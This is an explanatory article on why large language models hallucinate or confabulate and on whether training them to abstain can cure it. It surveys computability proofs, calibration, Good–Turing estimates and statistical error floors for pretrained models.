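# Confabulation and Overconfidence in Large Language Models: Inherent, or Curable by Training Models to Abstain?

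## Hallucination, confabulation, overconfidence and abstention defined

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, how the text is likely to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They answer many questions correctly, but sometimes they give fluent, specific and false answers in the same assured tone as their correct ones. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for, an example they report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it did not know.

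Such an answer is usually called a hallucination. Researchers disagree about whether hallucinations are inherent in the technology or better training could remove them. The dispute is harder to follow because they use the same few words in different senses.

### How a model produces an answer

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" gets nearly all of the probability. A sampling step picks one token and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

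p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

Chatbots do not always take the most probable token. Pantsar and Fabry (2024) explain in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* that picking at random among the most probable tokens imitates the variety of human writing. The same question can therefore get a different answer each time it is asked. A model that puts 95% of its probability on one date will give that date in nearly every run, but one that spreads its probability over a hundred dates is likely to give a new date each time, in equally fluent prose.

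The probabilities come from training. During pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to give the token that comes next a higher probability. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. A large model learns spelling almost perfectly because spelling follows regular patterns, but there is no pattern from which it could learn a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues note that if someone's birthday is missing from the training text, a pretrained model may complete a sentence about it with an invented date.

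Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers, collect people's judgements of its output, and reward the kind of answer people prefer. Pantsar and Fabry list the aims as coherent language, factual accuracy, and no harmful content. Developers can also use this stage to teach a model when to say "I don't know".

### Hallucination

A hallucination, the broadest of these terms, is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The definition includes unsupported statements because models often work from a document that the user supplies, and their answers can depart from it. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, distinguishes factuality (truth about the world) from faithfulness (agreement with the input). If an article states that the US drug regulator approved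 an Ebola vaccine and the model's summary says the regulator rejected it, the summary is unfaithful, which a reader can confirm from the article alone. The debate over whether hallucination is curable mostly concerns factuality, particularly on questions that a model answers from what it learned in training.

Even so, the category is mixed. The Oxford research group OATML complains in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) that "hallucination" has grown to cover almost every kind of error, although there is no reason to expect them all to share one mechanism.

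### Three uses of "confabulation"

In medicine, confabulation is the production of false memories without intent to deceive. It often accompanies brain damage or dementia. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking, may describe events that never happened. Patients who confabulate tend to be very sure of their memories, even despite contrary evidence. Korsakoff patients are prone to confabulate when the right answer to a question would be "I don't know", which is probably why the word appealed to people who study chatbots.

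Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*), define confabulations narrowly as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer changes with irrelevant details, such as the random seed used in sampling. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib under identical instructions sometimes names the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. Their definition excludes errors that a model repeats because its training data contained a common misconception, falsehoods produced in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

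Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that their method does not catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (April 2026) still defines confabulation narrowly, as answering without enough knowledge to support the answer, so that repeated answers contradict one another.

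In its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "confabulation" for any false content that a system confidently presents, including output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the system's earlier output. NIST treats "hallucination" as a colloquial synonym and notes a complaint that the word attributes human characteristics to machines. "Confabulation" is open to much the same complaint, since the word describes something that happens to patients.

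The narrow sense is more useful for asking about cures because it covers the cases where a model fills a gap in its knowledge with an arbitrary invention and the right answer would have been "I don't know."

### The dispute over the words

The terms "hallucination" and "confabulation" suggest different causes. A person who hallucinates perceives something that is not there, so "hallucination" suggests a fault in the input and a remedy such as connecting the chatbot to a database. But a model that answers from its training is not perceiving anything. "Confabulation" suggests a gap in memory that goes unnoticed, which would be remedied by detecting the gap.

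In 2024, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, proposed the term "bullshit" for what chatbots produce. They use it in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech without concern for whether it is true. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, where the speaker intends to mislead the audience about his aims, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind because its makers designed it to generate convincing text. On this view, true and false answers come from the same process, which is indifferent to truth, and repairing the model's inputs would not change that.

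*ChatGPT is not bullshit*, a rebuttal published in Times Higher Education, argues that the charge of bullshit misunderstands both the philosophy and the technology. The technology does pose a difficulty for the charge. The charge fits pretraining well, since next-token prediction rewards likely text whether or not it is true. It fits post-training less well, because developers reward factual accuracy there, among other things. How strongly they reward it, and whether they also reward admitting ignorance, are factual questions that can't be settled by calling the output "bullshit".

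Pantsar and Fabry reject all three words. They argue that a metaphor can fail because the two things it compares are too different, because no one can say how their parts correspond, or because the thing it borrows from is unclear. They prefer to speak of factual mistakes, and they expect any system that works by finding general patterns to make mistakes when content does not fit those patterns. Farquhar and colleagues agree that such metaphors need care, but they keep "hallucination" because its wide adoption reflects a real and important phenomenon.

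### One question asked ten times

An example shows how the terms differ. Suppose a small museum opened on 12 May 1931, and someone asks a model for the opening date ten times, each time in a new conversation.

The model might give ten different wrong dates, which is confabulation. It doesn't assign a high probability to any one date, so sampling produces a different one each time. OpenAI reports a similar real case, in which a widely used chatbot was asked for the birthday of one of the company's researchers and gave three different dates, all wrong.

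Or the model might answer "3 June 1931" all ten times. Here it has probably learned an error, perhaps from a web page that other sites copied. Asking again does not expose it, and a model that abstained whenever its answers disagreed would still give this one. (Ten identical answers are only informative if the sampling leaves room for variation. A system that always takes the most probable token will tend to repeat itself even when it is guessing.)

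In another version, the model replies "3 June 1931, but I am only 20% sure". The date is still wrong, but the model is not overconfident if about a fifth of the answers it gives with 20% confidence are right.

Saying that a model "knows" the date is shorthand for saying that it reliably gives the right date when asked. It implies nothing about belief or awareness. Experiments that test for such knowledge often ask the same question repeatedly. Farquhar and colleagues developed semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning.

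### Overconfidence and calibration

Overconfidence is confidence, stated or implied, that exceeds the rate at which the model is right. A model states its confidence when it adds a percentage or a phrase like "I think". It implies confidence when it gives a date without qualification, which a reader will usually take for near-certainty. The model is overconfident in both the ten different dates and the ten identical ones if it gives them without qualification.

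A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration is measured over many answers, so a single wrong answer cannot show that a model is miscalibrated. Kalai and colleagues borrow a comparison with weather forecasting from the statistician A. P. Dawid. At a minimum, a forecaster's average prediction should match the share of days on which it rains. Dawid's stricter requirement is that, for every level of confidence t, it should rain on a fraction t of the days with a forecast of t. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster can meet both requirements by predicting a 30% chance of rain every day, although such forecasts are nearly useless.

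In proofs about pretrained models, calibration has a related but weaker meaning that applies to whole texts. Kalai and colleagues take the set T of all texts to which the model assigns more than a certain probability. They measure miscalibration as δ = |q(T) − p(T)|, where p(T) is the chance that a text from the training distribution falls in T, and q(T) is the chance that a text generated by the model does. A model that gives every possible text the same probability has δ = 0, even if it has learned nothing about the language. So a small δ is not evidence that the model's stated percentages are accurate.

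Calibration error does not measure hallucination either, even when it is based on the percentages a model states. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy and describes it as loosely indicative of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues dispute this with two hypothetical models. The first gets every question wrong and gives 0% confidence for every answer. Its calibration error is zero because its confidence matches its success rate, yet it hallucinates 100% of the time. The second also gives 0% confidence for every answer but gets every question right, so it has a calibration error of 100% and never hallucinates.

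A minor objection to the always-wrong model is that an answer marked 0% hardly counts as a hallucination if a hallucination is something a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues observe, however, that some users disregard such warnings, so it may be better to withhold the answer. The objection does not apply to the always-right model, which is enough on its own to show that the two quantities can differ.

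### Abstention and coverage

Abstention means declining to give a definite answer for lack of knowledge. The simplest form is "I don't know", but a request for more context can also be abstention. Refusing to explain how to make a weapon is not abstention in this sense, because the refusal is meant to prevent harm and the model may well have the answer.

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers instead of abstaining. The error rate is the share of all questions that it answers wrongly. Kalai and colleagues report results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, and coverage can be calculated from these results. They ran GPT-5-mini with the question alone and also with an added instruction to guess if unsure, because only correct answers earn credit. The last row of the table is an imaginary model that replies "I don't know" to every question.

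| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97.4% |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With the plain question, GPT-5-mini was right on about 43% of the questions it answered, and o4-mini on about 21%. However, o4-mini answered a larger share of all the questions correctly, and the argument that scoring rewards guessing starts from this result.

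The figures also roughly indicate over-abstention, which is abstaining on questions the model would have answered correctly. When GPT-5-mini had to guess, it answered a further 61.7% of the questions, which raised its right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong ones by 55.9. If its other answers stayed much the same, it had abstained needlessly on roughly one in eleven of those further questions and avoided an error on the rest. Whether abstaining this often is worthwhile depends on how much an error would harm the user.

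The model in the last row never hallucinates, but it is useless because it withholds every correct answer it could have given. A low error rate therefore means little unless we also know the model's coverage.

### Three questions in one

The existence of that useless model makes "Are hallucinations inherent?" a poor question as it stands, because it runs three others together.

OpenAI accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because no model, however large or good at searching, could determine the answers to some real-world questions.

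OpenAI concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it does not know the answer. NIST calls confabulation a natural result of the way generative models are designed. These statements are compatible because NIST is describing what statistical prediction of the next token tends to produce, while OpenAI is describing what a model could do instead of guessing.

A useful model has to answer the questions it would get right and abstain on the others, which it can do only if something in its computation differs between the two. A model that always abstains doesn't need this difference.

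## Proofs that no computable system is always right

Some researchers hold that it is mathematically impossible for better training to remove hallucinations. Their proofs come from computability theory, which studies what computer programs could work out given unlimited time and memory. A function is computable if some program, given any input, eventually stops with the right output. Addition is computable, but in the 1930s Alan Turing showed that the halting problem is not. No program can correctly tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever.

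A language model is a program too, so these limits apply to it. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, used this fact to argue that no language model can be free of hallucination.

### The diagonal argument

Defining truth about the real world is hard, so Xu and colleagues work in a "formal world" where a computable function f gives exactly one correct output f(s) for every string of text s. A model h also turns strings into strings, and it always stops with some output. After training on i pairs of the form (s, f(s)), the model is written h⁽ⁱ⁾. The model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage i, h⁽ⁱ⁾(s) ≠ f(s) for at least one string s. A model that doesn't hallucinate must therefore match f on every possible string at some stage.

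The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose a program can list all the models of interest, with each stage of training as a separate entry. The list can be infinite and can include, for example, every model whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length. Xu and colleagues put all existing language models in that group. We can also list all possible questions and write every model's answers in a table. The numbers here are invented.

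| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **7** | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 7 | **4** | 1 | 5 |
| Model 3 | 3 | 2 | **1** | 8 |
| Model 4 | 7 | 2 | 6 | **5** |
| Truth f | 8 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

Each number in the bottom row is the bold diagonal number above it plus one. Model 1 is therefore wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on, so every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. The function f is still computable, because a program can find the correct answer to question 4, for example, by running model 4 on question 4 and adding one. So a program that isn't on the list answers all of these questions correctly.

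A small change makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions. The truth for question 4 is now one more than the largest answer that any of models 1 to 4 gives to it, which is 9, and every other question follows the same rule. Model 1 is then wrong on every question, model 2 from the second question onwards, and model 4 from the fourth.

The argument also works when the list contains only the successive stages of one model, so for any computable model there is a truth it never learns. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model cannot eliminate its own errors, for instance by reasoning step by step before it answers. They add that the theorem does not apply to a system that gets information about f from outside its training pairs, for example from a database or a calculator.

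The weak point is the step from this table to the real world. The proof constructs a truth to contradict a given set of models, but gives no reason to think that the facts people ask about behave like that. Xu and colleagues reason that the formal world is part of the real one. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* they say that for any model "there is a part of the real world that it cannot learn". Their concrete examples are heavy computations, such as listing every string of n characters over a two-letter alphabet, which for n = 50 means more than a quadrillion strings. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the magazine that the proof seems accurate but is too broad to explain particular confabulations. He added that chatbots also hallucinate on simple requests, where no such limit applies.

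### Counting "I don't know" as an error

The result depends on requiring a definite answer to every question. The definition counts any output other than f(s) as a hallucination, including "I don't know". A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would count as hallucinating on every question that has a definite answer, although it would never state a falsehood.

Given that requirement, the conclusion follows trivially from the halting problem, as Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) note in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*. A chatbot that must answer yes or no whenever someone asks whether a program will stop has to be wrong sometimes, because otherwise it would solve a problem that no program can solve.

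Xu and colleagues briefly discuss abstention. They say a model may decline any number of questions, but once it answers one from outside its training data, that answer is wrong in some formal world. This is true but weak. A pocket calculator hallucinates in the same sense, because some functions differ from addition, but that doesn't matter to people who want addition.

In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), Bowen Xu, who had no part in the earlier paper, objects to that paper's treatment of "I don't know" and to its assumptions that each question has one correct answer and that inputs and outputs can be any length. Most questions have many correct answers, because the same meaning can be put in different words. Real inputs and outputs have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many, and a model with enough data and resources could in principle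 learn them all.

### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it. They construct a single truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. (That truth cannot itself be computable, or some model would match it.) They also allow each question s a whole set of acceptable answers, F₀(s). They then ask how often a user would run into the errors. If S is a question drawn at random from those that users ask, the hallucination probability of a model h is

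HP(h) = Pr(h(S) ∉ F₀(S)).

They prove that a suitable training procedure can push this probability as close to zero as desired, whatever the correct answers and the mix of questions are. The procedure needs enough training examples, all correct and drawn from the same mix of questions that users will later ask.

The two results are compatible because an infinite set of questions can have a very small total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right on the first ten questions and wrong on all the others is wrong on infinitely many questions, but users get a wrong answer only once in every 1,024 questions they ask, on average.

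Their proof uses a deliberately crude procedure, the "Rote Memorizer", which stores every training question with its answer and returns an empty string for everything else. Because the probabilities of all questions add up to one, questions above a certain length are rare enough to ignore. Only finitely many shorter questions remain, and with enough examples all but the rarest of them will appear in the training data.

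The amount of data that counts as enough can be absurd. With 26 letters and a space there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of twenty characters, and in the worst case the memoriser must be trained on most of them. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no procedure can avoid this exponential growth without making assumptions about language. They aim to rebut the diagonal argument on its own terms, not to forecast how much data real models need, and they conclude that if hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the data or the algorithm is at fault.

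That conclusion seems right as far as the diagonal argument goes, but the guarantee behind it fails when users ask questions unlike those in training. Bowen Xu thinks this is the normal situation, because an intelligent system has to deal with a future that may not resemble its past. He also doesn't think abstention is a full answer. A system that knows that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2, even if it has never seen the question. Any system that goes beyond its records in this way risks being wrong, though his argument doesn't show how often.

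### The consistent reasoning paradox

The diagonal argument depends on a truth constructed to make the models wrong. Bastounis and colleagues instead start from ordinary arithmetic problems that a computer can solve. In one of their examples, a patient needs a total dose of 1 in the shortest total time from two chemotherapy treatments, which deliver 1/10 and 1/2 per second. The answer is to use only the faster treatment, for two seconds.

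Changing the two rates gives infinitely many such problems, and each can be worded in infinitely many ways. A question can even specify a rate by giving a program that computes its digits. Two rates given this way are hard to compare, because if their programs have printed identical digits for an hour, the rates may be equal or may differ at the next digit.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that if someone picks one wording for each problem, there is a program that answers every problem correctly. But a program that accepts all the wordings and always answers will be wrong infinitely often, however much time and memory it has. They define "consistent reasoning" as correctly answering every wording of the same problem, and call the result the consistent reasoning paradox.

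Anyone with access to the system's code can write down the questions it will fail on. Roughly, such a question specifies a rate with a program that contains the system's code. The program computes which treatment the system will recommend, then adjusts the later digits of the rate so that the other treatment is faster. If the system is written in MATLAB, the question needs to be at most about 3,300 characters longer than the system's program.

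Adding a second program to catch the errors doesn't solve the problem. Bastounis and colleagues show that no checker, even one that uses randomness, can beat a coin toss on every input. They summarise this as an AI "cannot be 'almost sure'", but their theorem concerns a guarantee for each input, including inputs designed to cause failure. A model could still be right on 95% of the ordinary questions to which it attaches 95% confidence.

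Their solution is a system that takes a question and a time limit of M minutes. If it finds the answer in time, it says "I know" and gives the answer with a correct explanation. Otherwise it says "I don't know". Whenever one treatment is faster, the system will find the answer if the limit is long enough. If the rates are exactly equal, every way of dividing the dose is equally good, and the system says "I don't know" however long it runs.

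Any system that is never wrong divides questions into those it can answer, given enough time, and those on which it always abstains. Bastounis and colleagues call this division its "I don't know" function. For their arithmetic problems, no program can compute the division in advance. A program can only approximate it by searching longer, which may move a question from "don't know" to "know" but never back. They conclude that a time limit is unavoidable and that a trustworthy system must be able to give up.

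Researchers disagree about what this means for chatbots. Anders Hansen (2026), who co-wrote the paper, now calls the division an "indeterminacy function" and argues that no modern chatbot computes one, so they will all go on hallucinating. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, also wants models to abstain more, but distinguishes this function from a chatbot that abstains when its confidence is low. He adds that the theorem does not strictly apply to current models, because nobody has shown that they reason as consistently as it requires. His reading is more careful, because the theorem shows that a system which always answers cannot be perfect on these problems, but leaves open how well a trained habit of abstaining would work on everyday questions.

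### The trade-off between soundness and coverage

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, treats the case of forced answers as settled and asks what limits remain when a system may abstain. Take a set S of numbers and, for each number x, the question "Is x in S?" A system F always stops and outputs Yes, No or Abstain. Only a wrong Yes or a wrong No counts as a hallucination. Imamura then defines two properties:

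- F is sound if it answers Yes only when x is in S, and No only when x is not in S.
- F covers a set of questions D if it answers Yes or No to every question in D.

A sound system that covers D is right about everything in D. A system that always abstains is sound but covers nothing, so the useful question is how much a sound system can cover.

The answer depends on an older result in logic, which is that some pairs of disjoint sets are computably inseparable, meaning that no computable set contains all of one and none of the other. Such pairs exist even among sets whose members a program can list one by one. Let A and B be such a pair, let S contain all of A and none of B, and suppose F is sound and covers both A and B. F must then answer Yes throughout A and No throughout B, so the set of numbers for which F answers Yes contains all of A and none of B. If F were computable, this set would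 be computable too, which contradicts inseparability. No computable system can therefore be sound and cover both A and B, even if it is free to abstain everywhere else.

Imamura's example is a formal theory, a set of axioms with rules for deriving sentences from them. Standard arithmetic with addition and multiplication is one, assuming it is consistent. Let A be the sentences that the theory proves and B the sentences that it refutes, meaning those whose negations it proves. Kurt Gödel showed that theories of this kind leave some sentences undecided, and the system may abstain on those. It only has to answer Yes to sentences in A and No to sentences in B, but even this is impossible because A and B are computably inseparable.

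For any such system F, a standard construction in logic gives a sentence G that is equivalent, within the theory, to "F answers No to G". Since F always stops, following its computation to the end settles G within the theory.

| F's answer to G | Status of G in the theory | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No | Provable | F is wrong |
| Yes | Refutable | F is wrong |
| Abstain | Refutable | F makes no error but misses a settled question |

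A sound system must therefore abstain on G, even though the theory refutes G. A programmer could add the right answer for G by hand, but the amended system would have the same problem with another sentence.

A system can search through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of the sentence or of its negation. This search gives the right answer for every sentence that the theory settles, but it runs forever on an undecided sentence, and the person waiting cannot know whether an answer is coming. With a time limit the search always stops, but it misses sentences whose proofs are too long to find within the limit. Imamura also shows that for certain harder pairs of sets, even a system that may run forever cannot be sound and cover both sets.

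The trade-off does not apply to decidable theories, in which an algorithm can determine whether any given sentence is provable. Examples are Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, and the theory of real closed fields, which describes the algebra of the real numbers. In principle, an algorithm can answer every settled question in these theories correctly, but it may be far too slow. Xu and colleagues list Presburger arithmetic among the problems on which models are prone to hallucinate, because deciding a sentence of length n can take on the order of 2^(2^(cn)) steps for some constant c > 0. Imamura adds that the existence of an algorithm is not evidence that a deployed language model will follow it.

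### Birthdays and court cases

These worst-case theorems prove that errors or gaps must exist somewhere among infinitely many questions, but they do not give an error rate. They are equally compatible with a model that gets half of all birthdays wrong and one that gets one in a trillion wrong. Imamura says that his own theorem does not estimate how often real systems hallucinate.

A computable system can answer questions about birthdays without ever being wrong. If its entries are correct, a table of names and dates can supply the birthday of everyone listed and return "I don't know" for everyone else. Court cases can be looked up in the same way. Scientific American reports that a federal judge fined a New York law firm $5,000 after a lawyer filed a brief, drafted with ChatGPT, that cited more than six invented cases. Undecidability cannot explain that failure, because a search of court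 records would have exposed the invented cases.

Many writers have nevertheless applied the theorems to everyday chatbots. Cossio infers from Xu and colleagues' proof that developers cannot eliminate hallucinations and should aim to reduce and manage them instead. Suzuki and colleagues complain that the press has treated the theorem as a practical limit, and cite Nature's *AI hallucinations can't be stopped* (2025) as an example. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) presents the proofs as part of a "theoretical ceiling".

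*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that these proofs matter in practice because users ask questions related to undecidable problems, such as whether a loop in their code will terminate or whether a set of assumptions contains a contradiction. This is a fair point about programming and mathematics. But undecidability means that no single method works for every loop. Many individual loops are easy to analyse, and a model can say that it cannot tell when it meets one that isn't.

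Ordinary models also lose correct answers when they abstain to avoid errors, because their confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. This problem is unrelated to computability. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* illustrates the loss with simulated data for a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. Cutting its errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of its valid answers. A better signal of when the model is right would change that figure but would not remove Imamura's limit.

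So the theorems do not contradict OpenAI's position that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. They rule out a computable system that answers every question correctly. In some areas of mathematics, they also rule out one that is always right when it answers and abstains only on questions without a settled answer. The theorems do not explain why models invent birthdays, and the statistical lower bounds on errors in pretrained models are more directly relevant to that problem.

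## Errors that come from learning facts from text

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, but a statement can be a good prediction and still be false. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a post about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. People write many such posts, so a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well. But if a model makes up a whole sentence like this, with a name, a restaurant and a day, the sentence is almost certainly false.

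Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated pretrained model must hallucinate some arbitrary facts. These are facts that can't be worked out from others, such as a birthday or what a stranger ate for lunch. The minimum hallucination rate is about the fraction of these facts that appear exactly once in the training text, even if that text contains no errors. The proof does not cover facts such as 572 < 120,523, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers.

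### Estimating what the training text left out

The number of facts that appear only once can be used to estimate how many never appear. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after Alan Turing, who devised it, and I. J. Good, who published it in 1953.

Suppose someone collects ten mentions of birthdays. Four are for Albert Einstein, three are for Marie Curie, and the other three are for people who appear only once each. The next mention has an estimated 3 in 10 chance of being about someone new.

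This is because removing one mention and comparing it with the other nine is like receiving a new mention. The other nine include the same person if the removed mention was about Einstein or Curie, but not if it was one of the three single mentions, so the person would be new in three cases out of ten. Ten mentions give only a rough estimate, but the typical error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of mentions.

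### Why a calibrated model has to invent

Suppose that facts that appear only once make up 20% of the mentions in the training text. About 20% of future text of the same kind will then state facts that are not in the training text. A model that only repeated its training facts would never produce a falsehood, but it would predict badly, because it would give no probability to those new facts. A calibrated model has to give about 20% of its probability to statements that are not in the training text. The training text doesn't show which of these are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

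For a training set of n documents, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ once-seen rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The once-seen rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. To measure miscalibration, Kalai and Vempala group statements to which the model gives similar probabilities, and compare those probabilities with how often the statements occur in real text. They suggest that perhaps half of posts about lunches describe a lunch mentioned nowhere else. If so, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it writes about.

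This version of the bound is of little use for birthdays because, with 364 wrong dates for every right one, the third term subtracts 300/364, or 82 percentage points. It also does not include questions or the answer "I don't know".

### The "is it valid?" task

Kalai and colleagues removed these limitations in their 2026 *Nature* article. They started from the idea that writing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. Researchers have studied recognition for decades and know what causes errors in it.

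In the recognition task, a classifier has to label each text as valid or as an error. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. Each text has a 50% chance of coming from the training distribution, which contains only texts in V. Otherwise, it is drawn uniformly at random from E.

Any language model can serve as this classifier without further training. It already gives each text x a probability, written p̂(x). The classifier accepts x as valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Theorem 1 then states that, for every language model,

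err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

- err is the probability that a text written by the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of texts that the classifier mislabels ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"). Tossing a coin would mislabel half of them, so 2 × err_iiv is close to 1 when the classifier has nothing to go on.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
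- δ is the weak, whole-text form of miscalibration, |q(T) − p(T)|, with the threshold for T set at 1/|E|.

The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a classifier can make. One is accepting an error. The model generates each accepted error with probability above 1/|E|, but that error appears in the classification task with probability only 1/(2|E|). The model therefore generates accepted errors at least twice as often as the classifier meets them.

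The other mistake is to reject a valid text. Suppose 20% of the training distribution consists of texts at or below the threshold. The classifier wrongly rejects all of them, so it errs on 10% of the task, since half of the task's texts come from that distribution. A calibrated model must also produce texts at or below the threshold about 20% of the time. But it gives each valid text in that range a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of its output. If that is 1%, the other 19% must be errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

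This argument does not depend on neural networks or on predicting one word at a time. OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the work attributes the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, although a particular design can add other errors.

### A floor of 18% for birthdays

Theorem 3 applies the result to arbitrary facts. Each question has one right answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers. The training text gives either that answer or "I don't know".

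If the training text never answers a question, nothing the model has learned depends on the right answer. Chance might as well pick it after training has finished. The classifier is then as likely to accept any particular wrong date as the right one, and does no better than a coin toss. Doubling its error rate on these questions gives their whole share of the total, which the Good–Turing estimate puts at about the once-seen rate, sr. In the supplement to their article, Kalai and colleagues work out how far the estimate can stray. For N training examples, with a probability of at least 99%,

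err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 above it counts the valid responses, which are the right answer and "I don't know".

If the training data mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million people have their birthday mentioned only once, the once-seen rate is 20%. With 364 wrong dates per person, the second term is 2/364, or 0.55%. The third is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 1.46%. Subtracting both from 20% leaves a floor of 18.0%, minus δ.

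With the same once-seen rate and other amounts of training text, the formula gives:

| Training mentions | Third term | Floor, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | None |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% |

For 10,000 mentions the bound is negative, which gives no information because no error rate can be below zero. The bound becomes positive only at about 330,000 mentions. Below that, the proof does not guarantee any errors, but a model trained on less text does not necessarily make fewer.

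For large samples, a calibrated system can have an error rate close to the floor. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that memorises every answer in the training text. On other questions, it outputs "I don't know" at exactly the rate that response appears in the text, and otherwise picks an answer at random. This program is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is at most 20.1% in the example with 100 million mentions.

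The minimum error rate also depends on the kind of fact. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, for example. Most capitals appear many times in the training text, so their once-seen rate is about zero and the theorem sets no minimum for them.

### The miscalibration term

All of these floors are "minus δ", so a model with a large δ can escape them. Pretraining tends to make δ small. It minimises a loss, which is the average of −ln p̂(x) over the training text. Let T be the set of texts above the threshold, and suppose we multiply the probability of every text in T by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one. The loss changes by

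−p(T) ln s + ln(1 − p̂(T) + s × p̂(T)).

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is p̂(T) − p(T), which has absolute value δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, so the model has not reached a minimum. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end pretraining with a small δ.

By contrast, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, because it no longer predicts text. If that phrase makes up 1% of the training text and 100% of the model's output, δ is 99% and the bound falls to zero or below.

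A much more useful model can also avoid the floor. Suppose a model behaves just like the training text on every question it has seen answered, and says "I don't know" to all the others. In the birthday example, it would give every birthday it had learned and never invent one. It would differ from the training text only on the unseen questions that people would have answered, which make up about 20% of the total. Its δ is therefore about 20%, enough to cancel the 18% floor.

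The example also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough. People who write about a birthday usually know the date. A calibrated model learns to answer as often as they do, but it doesn't have their knowledge. More abstentions in the text would make it abstain more often, but not specifically on the questions it can't answer.

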